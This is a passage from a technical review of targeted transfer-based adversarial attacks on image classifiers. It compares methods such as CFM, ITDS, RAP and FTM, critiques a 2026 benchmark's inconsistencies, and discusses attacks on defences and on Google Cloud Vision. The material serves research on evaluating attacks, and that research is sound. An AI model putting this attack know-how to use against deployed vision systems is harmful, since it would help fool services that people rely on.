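The claimed gain of 16.1 points matches the result for ResNet-50, and the claimed gain of 21.4 points matches the result for RegNet. If the claims come from these tests, each describes a single surrogate, and the average gain on transformers is only a little over half the claimed figure. The improvement over CFM is still substantial for most surrogates.

How much ITDS improves on BSR combined with DI depends on the surrogate. Averaged over all eleven victims, its lead was 15.0 points with RegNet as the surrogate, 14.2 with MobileNet-v3, 3.1 with ResNet-50 and 1.9 with VGG-16. With ResNet-50, BSR did better on three of the four transformers, and ITDS led overall partly because it did much better on ViT (44.4% against 28.3%). The two methods seem to help in different ways, since adding ITDS to BSR raised average success from 56.9% to 79.3% in a smaller test with five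 victims.

Stretching accounts for about half of the full method's improvement with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but much less with VGG-16. When Li and colleagues added it to CFM with DI, average success rose from 46.0% to 53.7% with ResNet-50, but only from 7.2% to 8.3% with VGG-16. The full method reached 20.9% with VGG-16, so most of the improvement there came from the untargeted gradients or from combining the two parts. Stretching also raised CFM's success on the surrogate itself, from 86.3% to 99.6% for VGG-16, so CFM's weak transfer from that network isn't only due to overfitting.

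The method is slow. It took 5.7 seconds per image, compared with 0.42 for CFM, so an attacker could run CFM with about 13 times as much computation in the same time. The appendix has no comparison at equal running time. Li and colleagues describe ITDS as more efficient than the transformation attacks Admix, BSR and SIA. ITDS does use less memory, but Admix (3.3 seconds) and BSR (4.5) were faster in their timings.

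### The worst case in image space

An earlier method also solves a min-max problem, but on the surrogate's input. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, first look for a small change $n$ to the current adversarial image that harms the attack most:

$$n = \underset{\|n\|_\infty \le \epsilon_n}{\arg\max}\; L(x'+n,\, t)$$

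They then compute the gradient at $x'+n$ and use it to update $x'$. The change $n$ is the reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), and, like FTM's feature perturbations, it isn't part of the finished image. Qin and colleagues let it be as large as the attack's budget, 16/255.

These methods aim to place the image in a flat region of the loss. If the loss is low at one point but rises steeply around it, a small difference between surrogate and victim may make the attack fail. Keeping the loss low even at the worst nearby point should make the attack less sensitive to such differences.

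Finding the worst point takes eight extra gradient computations per step. RAP slowed the attack early on, so Qin and colleagues left it out of the first 100 of 400 steps. This late start reduces the cost, but the attack still needs

$$400 + 300 \times 8 = 2{,}800$$

gradient computations, seven times as many as without RAP. FTM needs only 300 for its 300 steps, since it gets both gradients from one backward pass.

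The table shows targeted success in per cent, using the logit loss with momentum, blurred gradients and DI.

| Surrogate → victim | Without RAP | RAP | RAP with late start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 74.9 | 78.2 | 88.5 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 62.8 | 72.9 | 81.5 |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 10.9 | 28.3 | 33.2 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 44.9 | 64.3 | 74.5 |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 22.9 |
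| Inception-v3 → ResNet-50 | 1.8 | 8.3 | 7.5 |

On Google Cloud Vision, a stronger version of the attack that also used Admix got the target or a similar label into the ten returned labels for 342 of 500 images with RAP, compared with 232 without it.

Qin and colleagues also ran a control to help separate the effect of optimised interference from that of extra computation. They gave the attack without RAP ten randomly resized copies per step, which takes slightly more computation than RAP without the late start, at nine gradients per step. From ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, the copies raised success only from 10.9% to 11.2%, while RAP raised it to 28.3%. The gains on DenseNet-121 were much closer, at 2.0 percentage points for the copies and 3.3 for RAP. Combining the two gave 86.1% success on DenseNet-121, more than either achieved alone, so random and optimised changes seem to complement each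 other, as they do in FTM.

The flatness explanation is less certain than these results. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), which also seeks flat regions, acknowledges that little theory links flatness to transfer. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* argues that lowering the loss at the sharpest nearby point doesn't effectively flatten the surrounding surface. RAP could instead work by preventing the attack from relying on fragile patterns, which is closer to the reasoning behind FTM.

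In a direct comparison with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Liang and colleagues found that FTM succeeded more often than RAP and needed much less computation. The results in the two original papers suggest that the difference in success rate is small on some victim models. From ResNet-50, RAP with late start reached 88.5% on DenseNet-121 and FTM reached 89.7%. On Inception-v3, RAP reached 33.2% and FTM 70.8%, but part of that gap comes from FTM's stronger resizing, since RDI without feature mixing already reached 29.9%.

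## How the methods have been compared

Most tests of targeted attacks use the ImageNet-compatible dataset, a ResNet-50 surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and about 300 steps, but results for the same attack still differ widely. CFM averages 74.6% in its inventors' tests and 37.7% in a large independent benchmark. Much of this gap arises because the two averages cover different models, but some is unexplained.

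### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues reran published attacks under common settings for their February 2026 benchmark. They shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels and by default built each method on MI-FGSM. They didn't combine methods from different categories.

Each attack is tested on thirteen models. Eight are undefended: the surrogate ResNet-50, three other CNNs (VGG-16, Inception-v3 and MobileNet-v2) and four transformers. The other five are defences. AT is an adversarially trained network. Randomised smoothing (RS) classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. HGD, NRP and DiffPure use a network to clean the picture before classifying it.

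The published average covers all thirteen models, including the surrogate. The table breaks it down for eight attacks, in per cent.

| Attack | Published average | Surrogate | Seven undefended victims | HGD | Other four defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFT | 13.3 | 97.3 | 9.2 | 11.1 | 0.0 |
| Logit | 14.8 | 57.2 | 14.6 | 32.6 | 0.1 |
| ODI | 21.9 | 98.8 | 21.9 | 31.6 | 0.1 |
| CFM | 37.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 | 54.2 | 0.4 |
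| OPS | 37.7 | 84.4 | 23.7 | 70.0 | 42.4 |
| Everywhere | 41.3 | 99.8 | 54.0 | 56.3 | 0.6 |
| M3D | 46.8 | 88.5 | 61.9 | 80.2 | 1.5 |
| L2T | 56.6 | 100.0 | 77.6 | 86.8 | 1.5 |

The table mixes three categories of method, so it doesn't reliably rank the methods. ODI, OPS, Everywhere and L2T transform the input, M3D trains a generator, and Wang and colleagues class Logit, FFT and CFM as advanced objective functions. They warn that comparisons across categories may mislead, because an attacker can combine methods from different categories. M3D would probably need hundreds of generators to cover all the targets that the dataset assigns, so its results may be based on fewer classes than the other methods' results.

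Comparisons within a category also have problems because the categories are debatable. CFM is classified under objective functions, although it keeps the usual loss and changes the surrogate's features. DHF, an untargeted attack, also mixes in clean features but is classified as model-related. SASD-WS is classified as an ensemble attack, although it runs a single network. The targeted tables also leave out several recent attacks, including FTM, RaPA and S4ST.

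### Where the benchmark's text and tables disagree

In Wang and colleagues' table, the five input transformations designed for untargeted attacks average 31.9% and the four designed for targeted attacks average 20.7%, although they write that the targeted designs generally do better. They also describe Everywhere as the state of the art on nearly all models, but L2T, an untargeted design, equals or beats it on all thirteen.

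Wang and colleagues also write that FFT and Po+Trip improve on standard logit losses, but FFT averages 13.3% and Po+Trip 11.6%, while the Logit attack averages 14.8% and the margin loss of Weng and colleagues 14.5%. FFT does worse still if the surrogate is excluded, because its best result by far is on the surrogate. Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks on intermediate features consistently outperform attacks on the logits. Among the targeted attacks they tested, only CFM's results support this. They count Po+Trip as a feature attack, but it computes its loss from the logits.

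The printed formula for the success rate is the untargeted one:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\right]$$

The formula counts every adversarial image that receives any label other than its true one, $y_i$. Most of the targeted results can't have been computed this way. Even the weakest untargeted attacks score about 40% on the adversarially trained network, largely because the network misclassifies many clean images, yet no targeted attack except OPS scores above 0.3% there.

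OPS scores 45.2% on that network, 36.3% on randomised smoothing, 48.8% on NRP and 39.1% on DiffPure, and 23.7% on undefended models. It would be strange for an attack to hit a chosen class about twice as often on defended models. These results most likely count any wrong label as a success, as the printed formula does. Wang and colleagues also write that all the attacks in this table have limited effect on defences, which fits every row except this one. A real advantage is still possible, because untargeted OPS is very strong against defences. Until someone reruns it, the 23.7% is a safer guide than its published average.

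### Why CFM has two such different averages

Byun and colleagues reported an average of 74.6% for CFM over ten CNNs. CFM's average on the benchmark is 37.7%, mostly because the benchmark also includes five defences and four transformers. Without the defences, the benchmark average rises to 54.1%. Without the transformers as well, it rises to 65.8%, about nine points below the original result.

Both of these CNN averages include the surrogate, ResNet-50. Without it, the averages are 54.7% in the benchmark and 72.0% in the original tests, still a gap of 17 points. The choice of CNNs probably explains part of this gap. Byun and colleagues' victims included ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which are closely related to the surrogate and which CFM fools about nine times in ten. The benchmark's three victims are all less closely related to the surrogate.

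The base attack may differ too. Byun and colleagues added CFM to an attack with random resizing and blurred gradients, whereas the benchmark's default is plain momentum. In their tests on ten hard victim models, removing the resizing cut CFM's success rate from 42.8% to 9.3%. CFM's benchmark results don't seem to reflect such a large drop. Either Wang and colleagues kept the resizing as part of CFM, or something else in their setup compensated for removing it.

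One possible explanation is the surrogate's weights. Torchvision, a widely used library of pre-trained networks, has released newer ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation, and Wang and colleagues recommend them. If they used these weights themselves, their ResNet-50 isn't the network that earlier researchers attacked. A different surrogate could also explain why CFM's result on ViT changes in the opposite direction, from 4.3% in the original tests to 21.6% in the benchmark. A harder benchmark wouldn't explain that increase, though the two ViTs may also differ.

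### The Logit attack's failures on its own surrogate

Wang and colleagues report that the Logit attack reaches the target class on only 57.2% of images on ResNet-50, the network whose gradients it uses. They don't explain the low rate. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the same attack reached 98.7% on a ResNet-50 after only 100 steps.

The newer weights could be responsible, because the logit loss can let other classes' logits rise along with the target's, and this may do more harm on the newer network. Two results count against this explanation. The margin loss, which pushes down the highest-scoring other classes, reaches only 56.5% on the surrogate. CFM and Everywhere, whose original papers also used the logit loss, reach 99% or more.

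The Logit and margin rows are nearly identical on every model, which suggests that a shared setting explains the results. For example, the resizing or blurring may be too strong for this surrogate, or the run may have stopped too early. Running the Logit attack on the old and new weights, and changing one setting at a time, would show which setting is responsible.

Until then, we can't tell from the benchmark how much newer methods improve on the Logit attack. CFM succeeds more than three times as often as the Logit attack on the seven undefended victim models, but part of that lead may come from a badly configured baseline.

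### What the surrogate does to an average

Suppose an attack succeeds on a share $s$ of images on its surrogate and on a share $v$, on average, on the other $n-1$ models. The average over all $n$ models is

$$\frac{s + (n-1)\,v}{n}$$

Including the surrogate in an average makes weak attacks look better and the differences between attacks look smaller. An attack that always works on the surrogate and never transfers still averages 10% over ten models and 7.7% over thirteen. In Byun and colleagues' tests with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, RDI averages 14.2% and CFM 39.2% over ten CNNs, including Inception-v3. Over the other nine, the averages are about 4.9% and 32.9%. CFM is nearly seven times as successful as RDI on models the attacker hasn't seen, but less than three times as successful by the published averages.

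The average is even more misleading for attacks that use several surrogates. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the plain ensemble attack has an average success rate of 26.2%, higher than ODI's. It succeeds on between 40.4% and 99.7% of images against the four CNNs, but on fewer than 1% against every transformer and defence. Those four CNNs were the surrogates in the benchmark's untargeted ensemble tests. If they were also the surrogates here, almost all of the average comes from success on models the attacker already had.

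### Unequal settings and hidden costs

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) cover 23 attacks and 11 defences in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, the largest study of evaluation practice before this benchmark. They sort attacks into five categories and compare each attack with those most similar to it. They judge that only about half of earlier comparisons were fair.

Their clearest example concerns random transformations. SI, Admix and variance tuning process several copies of the image at every step, but the papers that introduced them compared them with versions of DI and TI that process only one. When every method used the same number of copies, DI, the earliest of the group, beat all the others. The paper that introduced TI also did not compare it directly with DI, which turned out to be consistently better.

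These comparisons mostly cover untargeted attacks and methods published by 2021. Wang and colleagues' untargeted results confirm the general point but also show later progress. DEM, a version of DI that averages over several sizes, scores 68.1% on average, well above Admix (56.6%) and SI (47.9%). Two newer transformations, BSR (74.0%) and L2T (76.4%), score higher than DEM, though they may not use the same amount of computation.

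The choice of how many steps to run can make a comparison just as unfair. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that some untargeted attacks that stabilise the gradient get worse with more steps, while targeted attacks usually need hundreds of steps to perform best. They recommend plotting success against the number of steps to show whether an attack was still improving or had begun to overfit.

Researchers disagree on how much computation to allow. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao and colleagues argued that a cap below several thousand steps makes little sense, because a real attacker could run the attack for longer. Wang and colleagues want future papers to report the computation used, because many recent attacks gain transferability by computing several gradients per step. A curve of success against total gradient computations would satisfy both, since it would show the best result an attack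 can reach and how much computation it needs to get there. A method that takes ten gradients per step would then be compared with a simpler one that runs for ten times as many steps.

#### Saving the image to a file

Many researchers test adversarial images without saving them, while the pixel values are still decimals. A real attacker has to save the image, and ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend saving each image as a PNG or JPG file before testing it.

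Saving an image to a file rounds each colour value to a whole number, so 113.4 becomes 113. Rounding never moves a value by more than half a level, which should matter little when the attack may change each value by up to 16 levels. It changes nothing if every value starts as a whole number and each step is exactly 2 levels, because every later value is then also whole. The benchmark's steps of 1.6 levels produce fractions, and so does shrinking the picture beforehand. JPG compression could do more harm than rounding, because it discards some of the fine detail that a perturbation may depend on.

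#### Visibility within the same budget

Two attacks with the same pixel budget can also differ in how visible they are, because their perturbations form different patterns. Using five measures of visible difference, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that almost all transfer attacks changed images more visibly than a plain PGD attack with the same budget. The images also differed enough between attacks for a classifier to identify which attack had made them.

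Methods may therefore improve transfer partly by making more visible changes, which success rates alone don't measure. This trade-off between transfer and visibility could be sharper for targeted attacks, since perturbations that transfer well sometimes contain recognisable parts of the target class.

### Knowledge a real attacker might lack

In most tests of transfer attacks, the surrogate and the victim learned the same 1,000 labels from the same pictures, even though such attacks are supposed to require no knowledge of the victim model. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, list 18 earlier attacks and find that nearly all of them shared training data and labels with the victim. They argue that this overlap exaggerates the threat.

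To test attacks without such help, they collected about two million images from Flickr and Google for ImageNet's class names. They trained surrogates to recognise 2, 14 or 25 classes, using roughly 1,000 images per class, and then trained generators against those surrogates. The victims were ordinary ImageNet networks. Generators trained against the two-class surrogates lowered the victims' accuracy by 10.7 to 20.5 percentage points, depending on the generator's size and the kind of noise it started from.

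Those effects are small, but missing knowledge isn't the only possible reason. A network trained on a few thousand pictures to separate two classes may be a poor surrogate wherever the pictures come from. The experiment also measures lost accuracy, not whether the victim models predicted a particular wrong class.

Inkawhich and colleagues' tests on broad classes are more relevant to targeted attacks. In those tests, different training pictures hurt the attacks much less than different labels did. An attacker may therefore lose less by not knowing the victim's training pictures than by not knowing its labels. The attacker must know at least some of the labels to choose a target that the victim can return.

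### Defended models

Strong defences stop nearly all targeted attacks from an ordinary surrogate. In the 2026 benchmark, apart from the doubtful OPS result, no attack has a success rate above 0.3% on the adversarially trained network or 0.4% on randomised smoothing. With 1,000 images, 0.3% is three successes, and random guessing would produce about one. The best result on DiffPure is L2T's 2.9%. On NRP, most attacks score below 4%, but the ensemble method SVRE scores 18.1%.

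HGD hardly protects against the stronger attacks. L2T succeeds on 86.8% of images against HGD, compared with 80.5% against undefended VGG-16. The other four defences almost always hold, so an average over all five combines very different results.

A defence that stops targeted attacks may still be vulnerable to untargeted ones. DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to remove perturbations, had done very well against white-box attacks, but Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found it vulnerable to transfer attacks whose perturbations contain meaningful patterns. Attackers can seldom make it predict a class they have chosen, but untargeted OPS fools it on 88.9% of images in Wang and colleagues' tests.

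The low targeted success rates also depend on the surrogate. Almost all the benchmark's targeted attacks use ordinary networks as surrogates, but Springer and colleagues found that targeted attacks on adversarially trained networks succeed much more often when the surrogate is slightly robust.

DRA, from *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, retrains the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real pictures. In the benchmark's untargeted tests, it scores 70.8% on the adversarially trained network and 85.7% on randomised smoothing, compared with 40.6% and 27.4% for MI-FGSM. A targeted version of that test would show whether the near-zero rates come from the defences or mainly from the usual surrogates.

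### Tests on commercial services

Attacks on commercial image-labelling services are the most realistic tests. Researchers usually choose Google Cloud Vision, which returns a list of labels with confidence scores. Its labels don't match ImageNet's, so researchers have to decide which ones count as the target class. The table compares five tests.

| Test | Surrogate | Images | What counts | Success (%) |
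|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, without and with RAP | ResNet-50 | 500 | Target or similar among ten labels | 46.4 and 68.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues, TTP and M3D | ResNet-50 | 100 for each of five classes | Target or similar among ten labels | 11.8 and 38.4 |
| Peng and colleagues, S4ST | Several networks | 100, five classes | Target or similar among the returned labels | Up to 70 |
| Zeng and colleagues, CFM without and with Everywhere | Slightly robust ResNet-50 | 100 | Target class | 26 and 47 |
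| Weight pruning, baseline and full method | Four CNNs | 100 | Similar label with over 50% confidence | 27 and 50 |

The last row comes from *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning* (2022), which used surrogates with some of their weights removed.

Only the M3D and S4ST tests follow the same protocol. For the others, a difference between rows could come from the attack, the number of surrogates, the choice of images or the definition of success. Accepting the target anywhere among ten labels is much more lenient than requiring it to be the top one. M3D's results are labelled "Top-1" accuracy, but according to the accompanying description, a test succeeds if the target appears anywhere in the list. The service may also have changed between tests, which span several years.

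Success rates can also depend on which labels count as correct. For the target "bulldog", the M3D paper accepted "dog" and "companion dog". M3D succeeded 61% of the time on "bulldog" and 24% on "grey owl", while TTP succeeded 25% and 0% of the time. Well over a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so if the pictures came from all over ImageNet, the service might correctly return "dog" for about a tenth of them before any attack. Testing the clean pictures would show how often the service already returned an accepted label.

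Many of the samples are also small. In the weight-pruning test, the full method succeeded on 50 of 100 images and the next-best method on 43. Chance would typically produce a difference of about seven images if the two samples were independent, and somewhat less here because both methods were tested on the same images. This result therefore doesn't establish which method is better. Qin and colleagues' gain of 22 percentage points on 500 images is about seven times the typical chance difference for that sample size, so it is much less likely to be due to chance.

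Despite these problems, several research groups have made a service they couldn't inspect return a label close to their target, often for around half the images or more. Targeted attacks can evidently succeed at high rates against models other than ImageNet networks, but the tests don't support a ranking of the methods.

### Attacks without a pixel budget

If the pixel budget were the main obstacle to targeted transfer, removing it should help a great deal. Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, tested attacks that generate a whole new picture of a particular subject, such as one dog or one teapot. Their baseline works as follows:

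1. FLUX, an image generator fine-tuned on a few photographs of the subject, produces a starting picture.
2. The attack takes the picture part of the way back toward noise, through 15 of the generator's 50 steps.
3. It runs those 15 steps forward again, each time using the gradient of a ResNet-50 to steer the picture toward the target class.

The experiment combined each of 20 subjects with each of 30 target classes. The resulting images made ResNet-50, the surrogate, predict the target in 93.3% of cases. On five other networks, the average success rate was 0.20%, or about six successes in 3,000 trials, and the target was among the top five predictions in only 2.17% of cases. Removing the limit on pixel changes didn't stop the attack from overfitting to its surrogate.

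Other attacks with no limit on the size of the change transfer well, such as the logit attack that Zhao and colleagues started from random noise. That attack didn't have to preserve a subject, and it ran for far longer than the baseline of Jiang and colleagues, which uses cross-entropy and only 15 guided steps. The loss, the length of the attack and the variety of its inputs may therefore matter more than the size of the permitted change.

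#### Drawing the target into the picture

Jiang and colleagues raised transfer rates by placing a second object, which they call a carrier, in the background. They tried pasting the subject onto a generated background, repainting the background before the attack, and repainting it during the attack. When the carrier resembled the target but belonged to another class, such as a minivan for the target "ambulance", the target class appeared in the other networks' top five predictions in 3.0% to 7.2% of cases. When the carrier was the target object itself, the rates were 34.2% to 55.1%.

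When a picture has an ambulance in the background, however, "ambulance" is a reasonable label. Even before any attack, the other networks ranked the target in their top five for such pictures about 36% of the time. The attack still had some effect. When Jiang and colleagues left out the cases where the target was already in the top five, the averages over pictures with the target and pictures with a similar object fell by only about four points, to between 16.7% and 26.2%.

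They also asked people to name the main subject of each picture, and the majority chose the intended one for 5,398 of 5,400 pictures. The carrier therefore stayed in the background, though a classifier that names it isn't necessarily wrong.

Jiang and colleagues support their results with a bound. They imagine an ideal classifier that judges correctly what a picture shows, and write $\gamma$ for the lead of the target's probability over that of the next class. If real classifiers differ from the ideal one by at most $\kappa$ on average, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the share $T$ of them that return the target satisfies

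$$T \ge 1 - \frac{2\kappa}{\gamma^2}$$

For $\kappa = 0.02$, a lead of $\gamma = 0.5$ guarantees that at least 84% of classifiers return the target, while a lead of 0.2 guarantees nothing. The bound holds only if $\gamma$ is positive, meaning the picture shows the target more clearly than anything else. It therefore gives no guarantee in the case for which Jiang and colleagues designed their attack, where the original subject dominates.
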